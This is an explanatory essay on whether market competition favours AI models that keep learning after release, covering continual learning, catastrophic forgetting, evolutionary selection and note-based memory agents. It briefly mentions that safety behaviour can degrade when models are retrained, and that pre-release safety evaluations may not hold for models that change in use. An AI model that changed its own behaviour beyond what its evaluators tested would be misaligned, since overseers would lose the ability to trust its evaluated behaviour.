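# Does competition favour AI models that keep learning after release?

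## What it means for a model to learn on the job, and for competition to select for it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to respond to text with text. Training sets the weights, and in almost every commercial model they then stay fixed from release until the developer replaces the model with a newer one. Such a model does not appear to get better at a job by doing it, as a person does. Researchers, developers and investors disagree about how much this matters. A model that kept learning after release might take customers from models that do not, or notes, long prompts and frequent new versions might already give buyers most of what they would pay for.

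Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means gaining new knowledge and skills over time without losing old ones. On-the-job learning is the narrower ability to get better at a particular user's or employer's work by doing it. People use both terms loosely, which causes much of the disagreement.

### From training to replacement

The weights start out as random numbers. In training, the program works through an enormous quantity of text, predicting each next piece, comparing the prediction with what came next, and shifting every weight slightly to make the prediction better. Later, people or automatic checkers grade the model's answers, and the developer shifts the weights again towards answers that get good grades. The developer then stops changing the weights, tests the model and sells access to it.

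The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this as a cycle of training, freezing, evaluating and deploying, in which the model never learns while users are talking to it. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a given model name do not change, that any update ships under a new name, and that each name has its own retirement schedule. The software around the weights, including the filters that screen for unsafe requests, can still change and occasionally alters the answers slightly, so a difference between one day's answers and the next does not mean the model has learned.

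A fixed model keeps the same weights from release until it is replaced. An adaptive model is one whose weights change in response to what it encounters during use. A generation is the period from one version's release to its replacement.

### A bookkeeping assistant and one firm's habits

Suppose a joinery firm with a dozen staff subscribes to an AI bookkeeping assistant. Most firms put van fuel under motor expenses, but this one charges it to the job the van was driving to, because the owner prices jobs that way. No textbook contains this rule. The assistant files a fuel receipt under motor expenses, and the office manager corrects it. The correction can end up in three places.

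The correction can stay in the current session. The model's next answer depends on all the text in front of it, including the correction, so the rest of Monday's fuel receipts go to the right jobs. This is in-context learning, which OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020. A session can hold as much text as a long book, but when it closes, the model loses that text and its weights are unchanged. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient functions well from moment to moment but cannot form new memories.

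The correction can also go into external memory. The software around the model writes a line to a file ("van fuel: charge to the job, ask if no job is given") and adds that line to the model's input on Tuesday. The memory can hold written skills as well as single facts. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that fetches a written skill from a library, acts on it, and rewrites it based on the results. In both cases the model's weights stay the same, and its behaviour changes because its input has changed.

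The correction can also go into the weights. A person or an automatic process turns the office manager's corrections into training examples and trains the model again, after which the fuel rule no longer has to appear in any text given to the model. A developer can leave the base model frozen and train only a small layer of extra weights for one customer. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article in Transformer, such a layer takes about as much storage as one short phone video. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module whose weights change while the model is running, and keeps the core frozen. Updating some of the weights during use is called test-time training.

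*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on sequences of workplace assignments, has a compact notation for all this. Write θ for the weights, *s* for whatever the system keeps outside them, and *e* for new experience. Learning is then an update rule *U* that takes the old state to the new one:

(θₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*(θₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

With a fixed model, the rule returns θₙ unchanged, so everything the system learns has to go into *s*, whereas with an adaptive model the rule also changes θ.

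### Three speeds

The place where a lesson is stored and the speed at which it spreads are separate matters, though people often run them together.

| Speed | What happens in the example | Where the lesson is | Adaptive model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a session | Monday's remaining fuel receipts come out right | Text of the session | No |
| Across sessions, for one customer | Tuesday's come out right because the software reads back a note | External memory | No |
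| Across sessions, for one customer | Tuesday's come out right because overnight training changed the firm's own layer of weights | Weights | Yes |
| Across all customers | Some months later a new version handles builders' accounts better for everybody | Weights of the next generation | No |

The last row is hard to classify because the product improves through use, but every version customers use is fixed. The developer collects corrections from thousands of firms (where their contracts allow it), trains the model on them, tests a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), and puts it into service. The distinction between this and learning on the job blurs as the interval between versions shrinks, and the makers of the coding tool Cursor have cut it to hours. Even so, this sort of retraining does little for the joinery firm, because retraining shared weights can capture only what customers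 have in common, and the firm's fuel rule is wrong for nearly everyone else.

People disagree about what counts as continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* runs all 17 of its test configurations with frozen weights, and counts what the agents carry forward in notes and skills as continual learning. The article in Transformer says that a chatbot with the same arrangement, a database of notes, cannot actually learn from its mistakes. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago quoted in the article, has a stricter standard than either: a system should gather its own training data from arbitrary new experience, work out what problem it faces, and take in the new material without overwriting the old. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, which could turn out true by the exam's standard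 but false by Liu's.

In *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose counting a change in a system as learning only if it persists. A model that searches longer before answering may answer better, but they do not count that as learning because the system is the same afterwards. This test seems right as far as it goes. Under it, Tuesday's note counts as learning and Monday's session does not, but it leaves open whether a note can do everything that a change of weights can. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that continual learning is not a single ability, and that some changes in the world call for new weights while outside software can handle others.

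### Catastrophic forgetting

The usual reason for not training on every correction is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on new material. Researchers described it in 1989, in networks tiny by present standards. It happens because the same weight serves many purposes. Suppose a toy model scores how strongly a bill belongs under motor expenses by adding two weights. The first counts for every fuel bill, and the second counts only when the bill comes from the joinery firm. General training has left them at 1 and 0, so every fuel bill scores 1. The model is then trained on the joinery firm's bills alone, for which the right score is 0. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so training lowers both equally and stops when they sum to zero, at 0.5 and −0.5. The joinery firm's bills now score correctly, but a dentist's fuel bill has dropped from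 1 to 0.5, though its right score is still 1. Mixing some dentists' bills into the training would have led to weights of 1 and −1, which score both customers' bills correctly.

Real language models show similar forgetting. Hou and colleagues cite measurements by Luo and colleagues on models of one to seven billion weights, in which reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge all declined as the models were trained on new instructions. The larger models in that range lost more. Tests on another benchmark, TRACE, showed losses in safety behaviour as well. However, Zheng and colleagues found that part of the measured loss was recoverable, because the model still had the knowledge but had lapsed in how it approached the task. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a ten-billion-weight model on a new body of text with almost no loss, largely by replaying a small share of the old text, the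 same remedy as in the dentist's-bills example but on a larger scale. Careful training can therefore reduce forgetting. Developers of fixed models face the problem too, since they build many new versions by training old ones further, but they can test for the damage before release. A model that keeps changing in service gives them less opportunity to do so.

### What selection requires

Competition "selects for" learning, in the biological sense, only if three conditions hold. The biologist Richard Lewontin set them out in 1970: individuals differ, the differences affect how many descendants they leave, and descendants resemble their parents. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet all three, with companies that have weaker designs copying stronger ones. In the bookkeeping market, the conditions are that some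 assistants learn in use and others do not; that learning makes customers more likely to buy or keep an assistant, or rivals more likely to copy it; and that the next generation keeps the ability to learn.

A model's successor can inherit the mechanism for learning, the lessons learned, or both. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares mathematical models of a population that must adjust after its environment changes. If behaviour is fixed at birth and the population adapts only through selection, adjustment can take arbitrarily long when the right behaviour starts out rare. If individuals learn and pass on what they learned, the time needed no longer depends on how rare that behaviour was at the start, and the population adapts faster provided learning is effective enough. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. It mostly does not happen in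 animals, but it is possible in software, though not automatic. A successor model can read the joinery firm's notes file as soon as it is deployed. Changes made to the old model's weights do not carry over to a successor with different weights, so the developer would have to train the lessons in again from the stored corrections.

A form of selection is easy to produce in AI agents, even when their weights never change. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set twenty copies of one fixed model to solve arithmetic problems for pay. The copies differed only in their written instructions. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones, whose instructions were altered versions of a successful agent's. Where the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Where it charged for the length of the output and ignored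 errors, accuracy fell to 10%, because shorter working came with worse answers. As the second result shows, a trait can rise or fall because it is correlated with something else that buyers pay for, which can make market data misleading. Assistants that learn, for example, might spread because they come from the developer with the best base model.

### Who does the selecting

Paying customers are the most obvious selectors. The joinery firm renews if it has to make fewer corrections over time, and it probably doesn't know or care whether the improvement came from saved notes or changed weights. Developers select earlier, when they decide what to build, and they see costs that customers do not. A provider keeps prices down by running many customers' requests through one shared set of weights, which it could not do if each firm had its own. Investors choose earlier still, based on expected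 sales, so their investments reflect what they believe about learning, not whether it is profitable. Laboratories that use their own models for programming and research are both customers and developers, so an ability that saves their researchers time could enter the next generation even if no outside buyer asked for it.

All of these selectors are people making plans. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare the process to domestication, in which a breeder picks traits for a purpose, and they think it doesn't fit Darwinian selection in the full sense well. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh (2026) call this distinction especially useful in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. The commercial market for assistants is a breeder setting,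 which makes the evidence harder to interpret, because breeders act on forecasts that can be wrong. A developer may drop a learning feature that customers would have loved, or add one that nobody wants.

Research fashion and chance can also look like selection. Google's Nested Learning paper, which proposed a model whose layers update at different rates, drew a crowd at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, though its largest model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, far below commercial size. Such attention can grow for years without any product gaining a customer. To check for the effect of chance, Pilgrim and colleagues included a condition in their experiment that removed agents at random, regardless of success. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but without this baseline a reader might have credited the market with all of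 the rise to 94%. No such baseline exists for the real AI industry. The nearest substitute is to check whether products with a learning feature gain or keep more users than similar products without it.

The other is a feature that everyone adds at once. Memory across conversations is now standard in the main chatbots. If every assistant on sale keeps notes, notes cannot explain why the joinery firm chose one over another, and selection has no variation to act on. Boudry and Friederich argue more generally that selection weakens when innovations pass freely between rival lines of descent. If one company's notes feature won customers and the others then copied it, that was a quick case of selection, but it was not selection if all of them added notes at about the same time because longer sessions had become cheap.

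There are three main views on how competition will affect learning after release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others hold that it is the capability today's models most lack, which implies large rewards for whoever supplies it. Others, such as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, expect ever larger systems to give results indistinguishable from human learning, so that fixed models are enough if they have good notes and are replaced often. A third group agrees that customers would like a model that changes with use, but expects cost, law and safety to hold it back. The safety concern is that tests done before release may no longer be valid for such a model, as the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026.

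## The view that learning after deployment is the missing capability

Patel reached this view by trying to hand over parts of his own job. He explained it that June in an essay on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), after spending, by his own estimate, more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce the show. He wanted a model to rewrite automatic transcripts for readability, pick out clips to post, and sometimes draft an essay with him passage by passage. He scored the models five out of ten on these tasks, although short, self-contained work that begins and ends in text should suit a language model about as well as any work can.

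### Patel's argument of June 2025

Patel was bothered less by the quality of models' work than by their failure to improve with practice. He thought a model's first attempt at many tasks might well beat an average person's. But a new editor learns what the audience likes, thinks about what went wrong last time, and is much better at the job after some months, while the user of a fixed model can only keep rewording the instructions. Patel's own editors became good by noticing many small things for themselves, without anyone building them a practice course for each part of the work. He concluded that people are useful mainly because they build up context and correct their mistakes, more than because of their raw intelligence.

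Patel uses the analogy of a saxophone lesson. A child learns by blowing, listening to the sound and adjusting. If the teacher instead sent each pupil away at the first mistake and asked the next one to play Charlie Parker from written notes on what went wrong, no pupil would learn the saxophone, however much the notes improved. Patel thinks users of language models are in the same position as this teacher, because they can teach a model only by rewriting the prompt.

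The analogy works because playing an instrument depends on tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words. It is weaker for lessons that can be written down, such as the joinery firm's one-line fuel rule. A feel for where to cut an interview probably can't be written down at any length. Most jobs need some of both kinds of knowledge, and Patel's argument bears on competition only to the extent that buyers are paying for the tacit kind.

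Patel grants that models learn within a session. When he drafts an essay with one, its first few suggestions are bad, but they become good after he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it the result. When the session ends, the model loses what it learned. Software can try to preserve this by summarising the session and carrying the summary forward, as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was already doing. Patel expected such summaries to be brittle outside programming, where less of the work is text, and he had seen them fail even in programming. He and Claude Code would work out an optimisation with some effort, the summary would leave out the reason for it, and the model would then undo it. This example supports him less than his saxophone example does, since one more sentence in the summary would have prevented the mistake.

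Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told Patel on his podcast that white-collar work would be automated within about five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on those tasks is easy enough to collect. Patel estimated that under 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped then. He expected models to take over plenty of subtasks, but he was still paying a person to rewrite his transcripts, which Claude 4 Opus could already do, because the person would learn his preferences. The 25% is a judgement with no calculation behind it, and nobody can check it now because progress did not stop.

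### What the laboratories were paying for

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) treats AI companies' spending on training environments as a sign that they expected their models to go on learning poorly at work. The companies were paying a chain of suppliers to build these simulated workplaces, where a model could practise tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel and have its results checked. Employers do not make new recruits rehearse every program they might ever use. Patel argued that this money was wasted if models were soon going to learn on the job, and he thought the companies knew what they were doing.

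One reply is that building a skill in once costs less than having every customer's copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is peculiar to one workplace. At a dinner he heard a biologist describe examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel agrees that it could be done, but the training would have to fit the way that laboratory prepares its slides, and the laboratory's next small task would need another training process, each costing more than the task is worth. A human assistant needs only to hear the rule, try it and take some correction.

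He sees the same problem in robotics. With a little practice, people can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely, so the hardware must be good enough. The missing piece is a system that learns as quickly as a human operator. Without it, developers have to go into a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

Patel infers more about what the companies expected than their spending supports. A company that foresaw a human-like learner in three years would still pay to train its models to use Excel today if customers would pay for that skill next year. The spending shows at most that the companies did not expect such a learner before the training environments had earned back their cost.

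The spending is also evidence of what competition was rewarding. Developers competing for customers in 2025 thought it worth paying to add skills to a model's weights before release. This does not prove that buyers were indifferent to learning, since no assistant on sale could learn in Patel's sense. Developers were still paying for such skills a year later. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, a November 2026 blog post by invertedpassion (2026), put the industry that generates this training data at $10 billion and growing fast, with laboratories buying training environments by the thousand, for work as specialised as cross-border leveraged buyouts.

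### Pooling what the copies learn

An assistant that learned like a good employee would be a better product, but Patel expects a much larger effect because software can be copied. A developer could run copies of one model in many jobs and combine what they learn, so that in effect a single AI would be learning every job in the economy at once. In June, Patel thought such a system might quite rapidly become superintelligent, meaning better than people at nearly everything, without any further progress in algorithms. In December he described a mechanism that he credits to Beren Millidge, who runs the technical side of the AI company Zyphra. Specialised agents do jobs and learn from them, and the developer periodically trains a central "hive mind" model on what they have learned.

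This could make the market very lopsided. The developer with the most copies at work would collect the most experience, which would improve its model and win it more customers, and so more experience. In biological terms, the advantage of the trait would grow as the trait spread. Patel quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as calling this "game set match", and agrees that it would be if one company suddenly had a complete solution.

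Patel does not expect that to happen. He thinks continual learning will arrive in stages, as in-context learning did, and that rivals will try the first version, work out how it works, and copy it. He says earlier advantages that should have compounded, such as data from chat users, have not kept any company ahead for long. He also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal on the job, but the millionth would seldom learn anything important that the others had not. He guesses that the gains would follow a power law in the number of copies.

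The value of a lead then depends on how steep the power law is. Suppose the share of situations that the pooled model still fails to handle is *N*^(−1/2), where *N* is the number of copies at work. That share is about 0.3% with 100,000 copies and 0.1% with a million, and most customers would never notice the difference of 0.2 percentage points. If the share falls more slowly, as *N*^(−1/10), the figures are about 32% and 25%, and customers might well notice the difference. Both exponents are invented, as Patel does not offer one.

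The pooling argument is also in some tension with the macrophage story. Patel wants models that learn on the job because so much of each job is local. But the more local a lesson is, the less useful it is to the other copies. A rule for reading one laboratory's slides doesn't help a laboratory that stains its slides differently. The copies could presumably still share general skills, such as knowing what to ask in the first week of a bookkeeping job.

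*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) offers a different reason to think that putting models to work brings an advantage. It argues that AI systems get good at whatever they can practise, and that for most work the material to practise on does not exist. Programmers have left a huge public record of actual programs, but for closing a funding round there is only commentary and advice, which is like trying to learn chess from commentary without ever seeing the games. Reed thinks simulation can't supply the missing material, partly because success often depends on what customers want, and nobody knows that until someone offers them something. He also doubts that researchers could tell a good continual-learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on.

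If Reed is right, whoever has access to real work benefits. But a developer does not need an adaptive model to benefit, since it can also use records of customers' work to train the next generation of a fixed model.

### Learning from experience

Other researchers reached similar conclusions for different reasons. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that he was right to press for continual learning. Sutskever starts by observing that models generalise much worse than people. He imagines two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the 100-hour student to have the better career, and Sutskever says today's models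 are like the 10,000-hour student, only more so.

One explanation for why people learn quickly is that evolution has already given them most of what they need. Sutskever finds this plausible for seeing and moving, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but much less so for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. He infers that people have a better method of learning and that a machine could have it too. He said he had opinions about the method but could not discuss them freely.

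On this view, a finished AI would still have to learn its job. Sutskever points out that people don't arrive knowing every job, but have a foundation and rely on continual learning for the rest. He pictures the product as "a superintelligent 15-year-old" who goes out to become a programmer or a doctor and needs a period of trial and error on the job. When Patel raised the possibility of merging copies, Sutskever said that very rapid economic growth was possible, but that it was hard to know how rapid.

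His account of competition suggests why such a learner might be slow to arrive. Companies all put more data and computing power into a known recipe because it was a low-risk investment, and he says the field ended up with "more companies than ideas". Research into a new way of learning is a much riskier use of the same money. Selling products also draws a company into a "rat race" with difficult trade-offs. This is one reason his own company, which had raised $3 billion, planned to stay out of the market for the time being. Customers could therefore value an ability highly and still wait years for it, because competition leads companies to spend on improvements they can predict.

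David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts), argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human writing that could still improve a strong model. They add that human writing cannot contain discoveries nobody has made yet. An agent that acts and sees the results generates new data, which improves as the agent does. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

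They want future agents to learn from one long stream of experience, whereas today's assistants carry little or nothing from one conversation to the next. They also want agents to be scored on the consequences of their actions. A health assistant, for example, would learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate over many months rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice, because an expert cannot reward a good strategy that they fail to recognise.

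AlphaProof is an easy case because software can check every step of a formal proof. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind did not move from simulations to open-ended problems, though they think the field is now ready to do so. They say an agent may adapt "by any means", including changing its weights and adapting in context. They argue that agents should learn from long experience, and a fixed model with very good notes could meet that requirement.

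### A world too large for a fixed model

By 2026 Sutton wanted more than that. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview with two of the venture capital firm's partners, he complained that in current assistants "the weights never change". When one host replied that assistants keep memories about their users, Sutton answered that new concepts are formed in the weights, and that this should not happen just once.

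The theory behind this view is the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton published in 2024 and which says that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. The argument for it is that the world contains other agents, and two equally large systems cannot each hold a complete model of the other. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is. A model that keeps learning can concentrate its capacity on its present surroundings and readjust when they change, whereas a fixed model must spread its capacity over everything it might meet. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes continual learning on this view as tracking the world rather than memorising it.

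*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that Javed and Sutton do not expect bigger computers to solve the problem eventually, partly because more computing power also lets us sense the world in finer detail, which leaves more to model. The paper contrasts their idea with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that models would converge on the underlying function that generates reality. If that is true, a system with broad enough training should cope with the real world without any more learning.

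No description of reality that a developer could assemble before release will include how the joinery firm's owner likes to price jobs, so something has to change afterwards. Adding a line to a notes file is enough. The big world hypothesis implies that a system must keep updating, but it does not determine whether the update should go into the weights θ or the stored material *s*.

Javed supports his argument for learning in the weights with the example of people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, because everything they know about walking depends on that sense. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. A brain can discard something that was true for twenty years and relearn what depended on it, and Javed wants AI systems to be able to do the same. The argument is persuasive for a robot with a broken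 sensor, but it is less clear how often office work requires such deep relearning.

They do count Cursor's retraining of its models on users' behaviour as continual learning, though an inefficient form. Cursor makes one update from thousands of people's behaviour, and Javed wants to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" about it.

Developers batch the data in this way because updating on one example at a time causes catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls this forgetting "totally curable". Part of his cure is to give every weight its own step size, which sets how far a single example can move it. In the toy model of fuel bills, the general weight and the joinery firm's own weight moved equally, to 0.5 and −0.5, which made the dentist's score wrong. If the general weight moves only a hundredth as far as the firm's at each step, the weights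 settle at about 0.99 and −0.99. The joinery firm's bills still score 0, and the dentist's bill scores 0.99, close to the correct 1.

The hard part is knowing which weights should change slowly. The system would have to learn this along with everything else, so Javed thinks the method won't work on an existing model and requires training a new one from scratch. The other part of the cure, an algorithm called continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights, because a network that trains for a long time otherwise loses the variety it started with. Sutton and Javed hoped to combine these ideas well within a couple of years, so for large models "curable" is a forecast. Sutton also mentioned that he had been talking to his hosts about investing.

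Javed expects any such model to do worse than the current ones before it does better, and he thinks the big laboratories are too "locked into a product" to accept that. Evolutionary biologists have a similar idea, the fitness valley, in which selection for immediate results cannot reach a better design because every route to it passes through worse ones. On this account, competition could keep adaptive models off the market even if customers would prefer them, and an outsider would have to build the first one. Patel expects nearly the opposite. He thinks the public will see a broken early version long before a good one, because laboratories gain from releasing any innovation quickly. The two may have different things in mind, since a laboratory can add a crude learning feature to an existing model but not a new way of training.

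Sutton and Javed also expect many minds with a single design, each with its own experience, rather than one pooled mind, because no system could learn everything. The big world hypothesis therefore strengthens the case that models need to learn in use, but reduces the advantage that Patel imagined for whoever combines all the copies into one mind.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with much of the June essay, including the doubt that AI would replace most office workers without further progress. In a comment beneath it on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he disputed the claim that reinforcement learning is different in kind from what Patel's editors do. He suggested that people at work mostly notice, or hear from a colleague, that something has gone well or badly, and then adjust. A model could do the same, though currently less well.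 Models are poor at checking their own work, and especially at judging it in a way that stays reliable once they are trained to satisfy the judge. They also have low sample efficiency, meaning they learn little from each attempt. Greenblatt regarded both as differences of degree and said both were improving, though he gave no figures.

A difference of degree can still decide who gets the work. If an editor needs five corrections to pick up a habit and a model needs five thousand, one podcast will never supply enough, but an AI company might. A reader commented under Patel's December essay that a developer with tens of thousands of copies at work could gather a thousand times more data for each skill than a person needs, and still master new skills sooner than a person does. The reader made an exception for skills like winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand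 different wars. Patel's macrophage example is another exception, because only one laboratory prepares its slides in that way.

Greenblatt also thought that something other than learning was holding models back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, AI agents working alone on software did worse than a person given three hours, and he attributed this to the agents being confused or bad at acting independently. A person can hardly learn much on the job in three hours. On this view, laboratories had not built learning into their products because they could gain more by fixing other faults first, which is a plausible explanation for the spending that Patel treated as evidence.

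Greenblatt guessed that ordinary retraining on examples, with a little reinforcement learning, would handle the podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet packaged this as an easy feature. He seems to have been at least partly right. By November 2025, Patel was saying in a paid message for the data company Labelbox that it had helped him generate exactly the data he needed to create a tool that produces transcripts that read like essays. So custom training could do one of the June tasks, but it took the sort of special effort that Patel thinks no one will make for every small part of a job.

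Greenblatt agreed that human-level sample efficiency would be enormously powerful, and supported this with a rough calculation. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon. One such run would equal more than 3,000 lifetimes of computing, so a model that learned as well as a person from the same amount of computing would far surpass any person almost at once. He inferred that AI will probably automate AI research before it learns that efficiently, or else that efficient learning will need much more computing per example. In the second case, each lesson learned on the job would take a lot of computing, and the rapid rise that Patel described would be slower.

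### Patel's examples in late 2026

Models were far more capable by then, so a lack of general ability was a less convincing explanation for their failing at a simple job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on 24 November, Patel (2026) said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor". He still thought that models were less productive because they lacked basic learning abilities. Video editing is the job he started with, but this is still one employer's account of one job.

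The task of picking clips is now a weaker example. A sponsor's message in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, describes how his team uses an agent called Grok Bot. When an editor posts a rough cut, the agent goes through the transcript, matches Patel's notes to the moments they refer to, suggests edits, and sends him its best candidates for clips. The message is an advertisement, and the team still includes human editors. But the agent works from a written file of Patel's preferences, the kind of summary he had expected to be too brittle for this work.

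In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil did not expect robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed until the following year.

Patel's and Greenblatt's views explain equally well why a model can settle famous mathematical problems but cannot edit a video. Software can check a proof but not whether an interview is well cut, so a model that is bad at judging its own work would be strong at mathematics and weak at editing however well it retained its lessons. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, made a similar point in Patel's September discussion, saying that models still run into places where they have worse judgement or cannot check themselves well enough. A better test would be a job like the joinery firm's accounts, where the corrections are clear and the rules are local. If a model kept getting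 the accounts wrong after many corrections, poor self-checking would not explain it.

In December 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that automated researchers who lacked a child's ability to learn could discover how to build a human-like learner. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects automated research to produce AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, because AI research, like mathematics, has many measures of success that a machine can check. He also cites METR, an evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. According to invertedpassion, METR found that the rate of progress there had roughly doubled since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. Patel still thinks today's models lack the ability to learn on the job, but he no longer thinks a developer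 needs that ability to pull ahead, because fixed models that are very good at research could work out how to build the learner.

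## The view that fixed models with notes and frequent replacement are enough

If fixed models are good enough at research to design their own successors, customers may also get by without a model that learns on the job. Nathan Lambert expects they will, because he thinks larger systems will give results indistinguishable from human learning. His prediction is hard to refute, because its supporters can answer any failure by saying that the systems are still too small.

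In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Patel that nobody had solved continual learning, but he thought less depended on it than Patel did. He thought models would have transformed the economy even if they had stayed at their mid-2025 level, because businesses would have rebuilt their work around what models do well. If a company can divide an employee's job up differently, it does not need an AI that fits that job exactly.

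Mowshowitz also thought that Patel had put too little work into his tools to judge what was possible. Patel had spent about a hundred hours on them, whereas a good employee needs years of schooling and training, and many employers lose money on recruits at first. Mowshowitz cites a rough estimate by Claude Opus that people spend one hour learning for every two hours of work, and do a little less than half of that learning on the job. At that rate, someone who works 2,000 hours a year also spends nearly 500 hours learning on the job. But employees put in most of those hours themselves, whereas Patel had to put in the hundred hours for his tools. An employer who has to do an AI assistant's learning for it spends time that a human recruit would mostly spend instead.

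### Specialising a model for an industry, then a firm

Customers who need more than notes can fine-tune a model by training it further on a narrower set of examples. They can do this in layers. A software company might train a general model on bookkeeping and then train a version for the building trade, and a large construction firm might train that version again on its own ledgers. Each layer leaves less for the notes to cover, and the result is still a fixed model.

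Mowshowitz thinks that a model could already learn the kind of preferences Patel wanted through small added layers of weights, and that a customer could retrain the whole system from time to time. He adds that employers can accept a specialised model that is bad at everything outside its job, as they do with people, as long as it recognises unfamiliar cases and passes them to a supervisor.

Fine-tuning suits large organisations better than small ones. A construction firm with thousands of staff produces enough corrections to train on, but a joinery firm with a dozen may not. According to Mowshowitz, few customers had invested much in fine-tuning because general models were improving so fast that the effort was hard to justify. He expects the investment to become worthwhile if progress slows. Frequent replacement makes fine-tuning less worthwhile because the firm has to pay for the training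 again with every new model.

### How an agent learns through notes

Harrington and colleagues write that researchers now largely treat continual learning as a problem of managing context, the text that a model has in front of it. Three papers from 2026 built and tested agents that learn in this way, with fixed weights and external memory. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested Spark, a memory service sold by their own employer, The Memory Company. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, introduced a system called StepLearn. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, studied what happens when an agent uses a lesson on the wrong kind of task. The process is roughly the same in all three:

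1. The agent does a task, and the software records what it saw and did.
2. Feedback arrives. It may be a bare verdict of success or failure, or it may include the right answer. StepLearn also counts error messages and changes on the screen, so it can pick up a lesson before the task is over.
3. A model turns the record and the feedback into a short rule. Spark asks for the form "when this happens, do that". If the agent knows only that it failed, it may write down what to avoid, but it may not guess at the right answer.
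4. The system tests the rule. StepLearn lets a new rule guide the rest of the current session, then hides it from later sessions while checking whether its predictions come true in them. Cheng and colleagues run the agent on the same programs with the old instruction and the new one, and compare the results.
5. The system stores the rule. Spark files it under a question that a future agent might ask, and merges it with any existing rule that means the same.
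6. In a later session, the agent or the software around it searches the store and adds the matching rules to the model's input.

In step 4, StepLearn counts the later sessions that confirm or contradict a rule. By default, the rule enters permanent memory if at least two sessions confirm it and they make up at least 67% of those counted. A rule with three confirmations and one contradiction qualifies, but one with two of each does not. Spark has no comparable test before a rule goes into use, although it filters out low-value notes and later prunes the store.

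A model seems to have enough room for such notes. If the bookkeeping assistant writes 200 words of new notes on each of 250 working days, it has 50,000 words after a year, about the length of a short novel. A model can read all of that at the start of a session, or it can keep a page of essentials in its input and look up the rest when needed.

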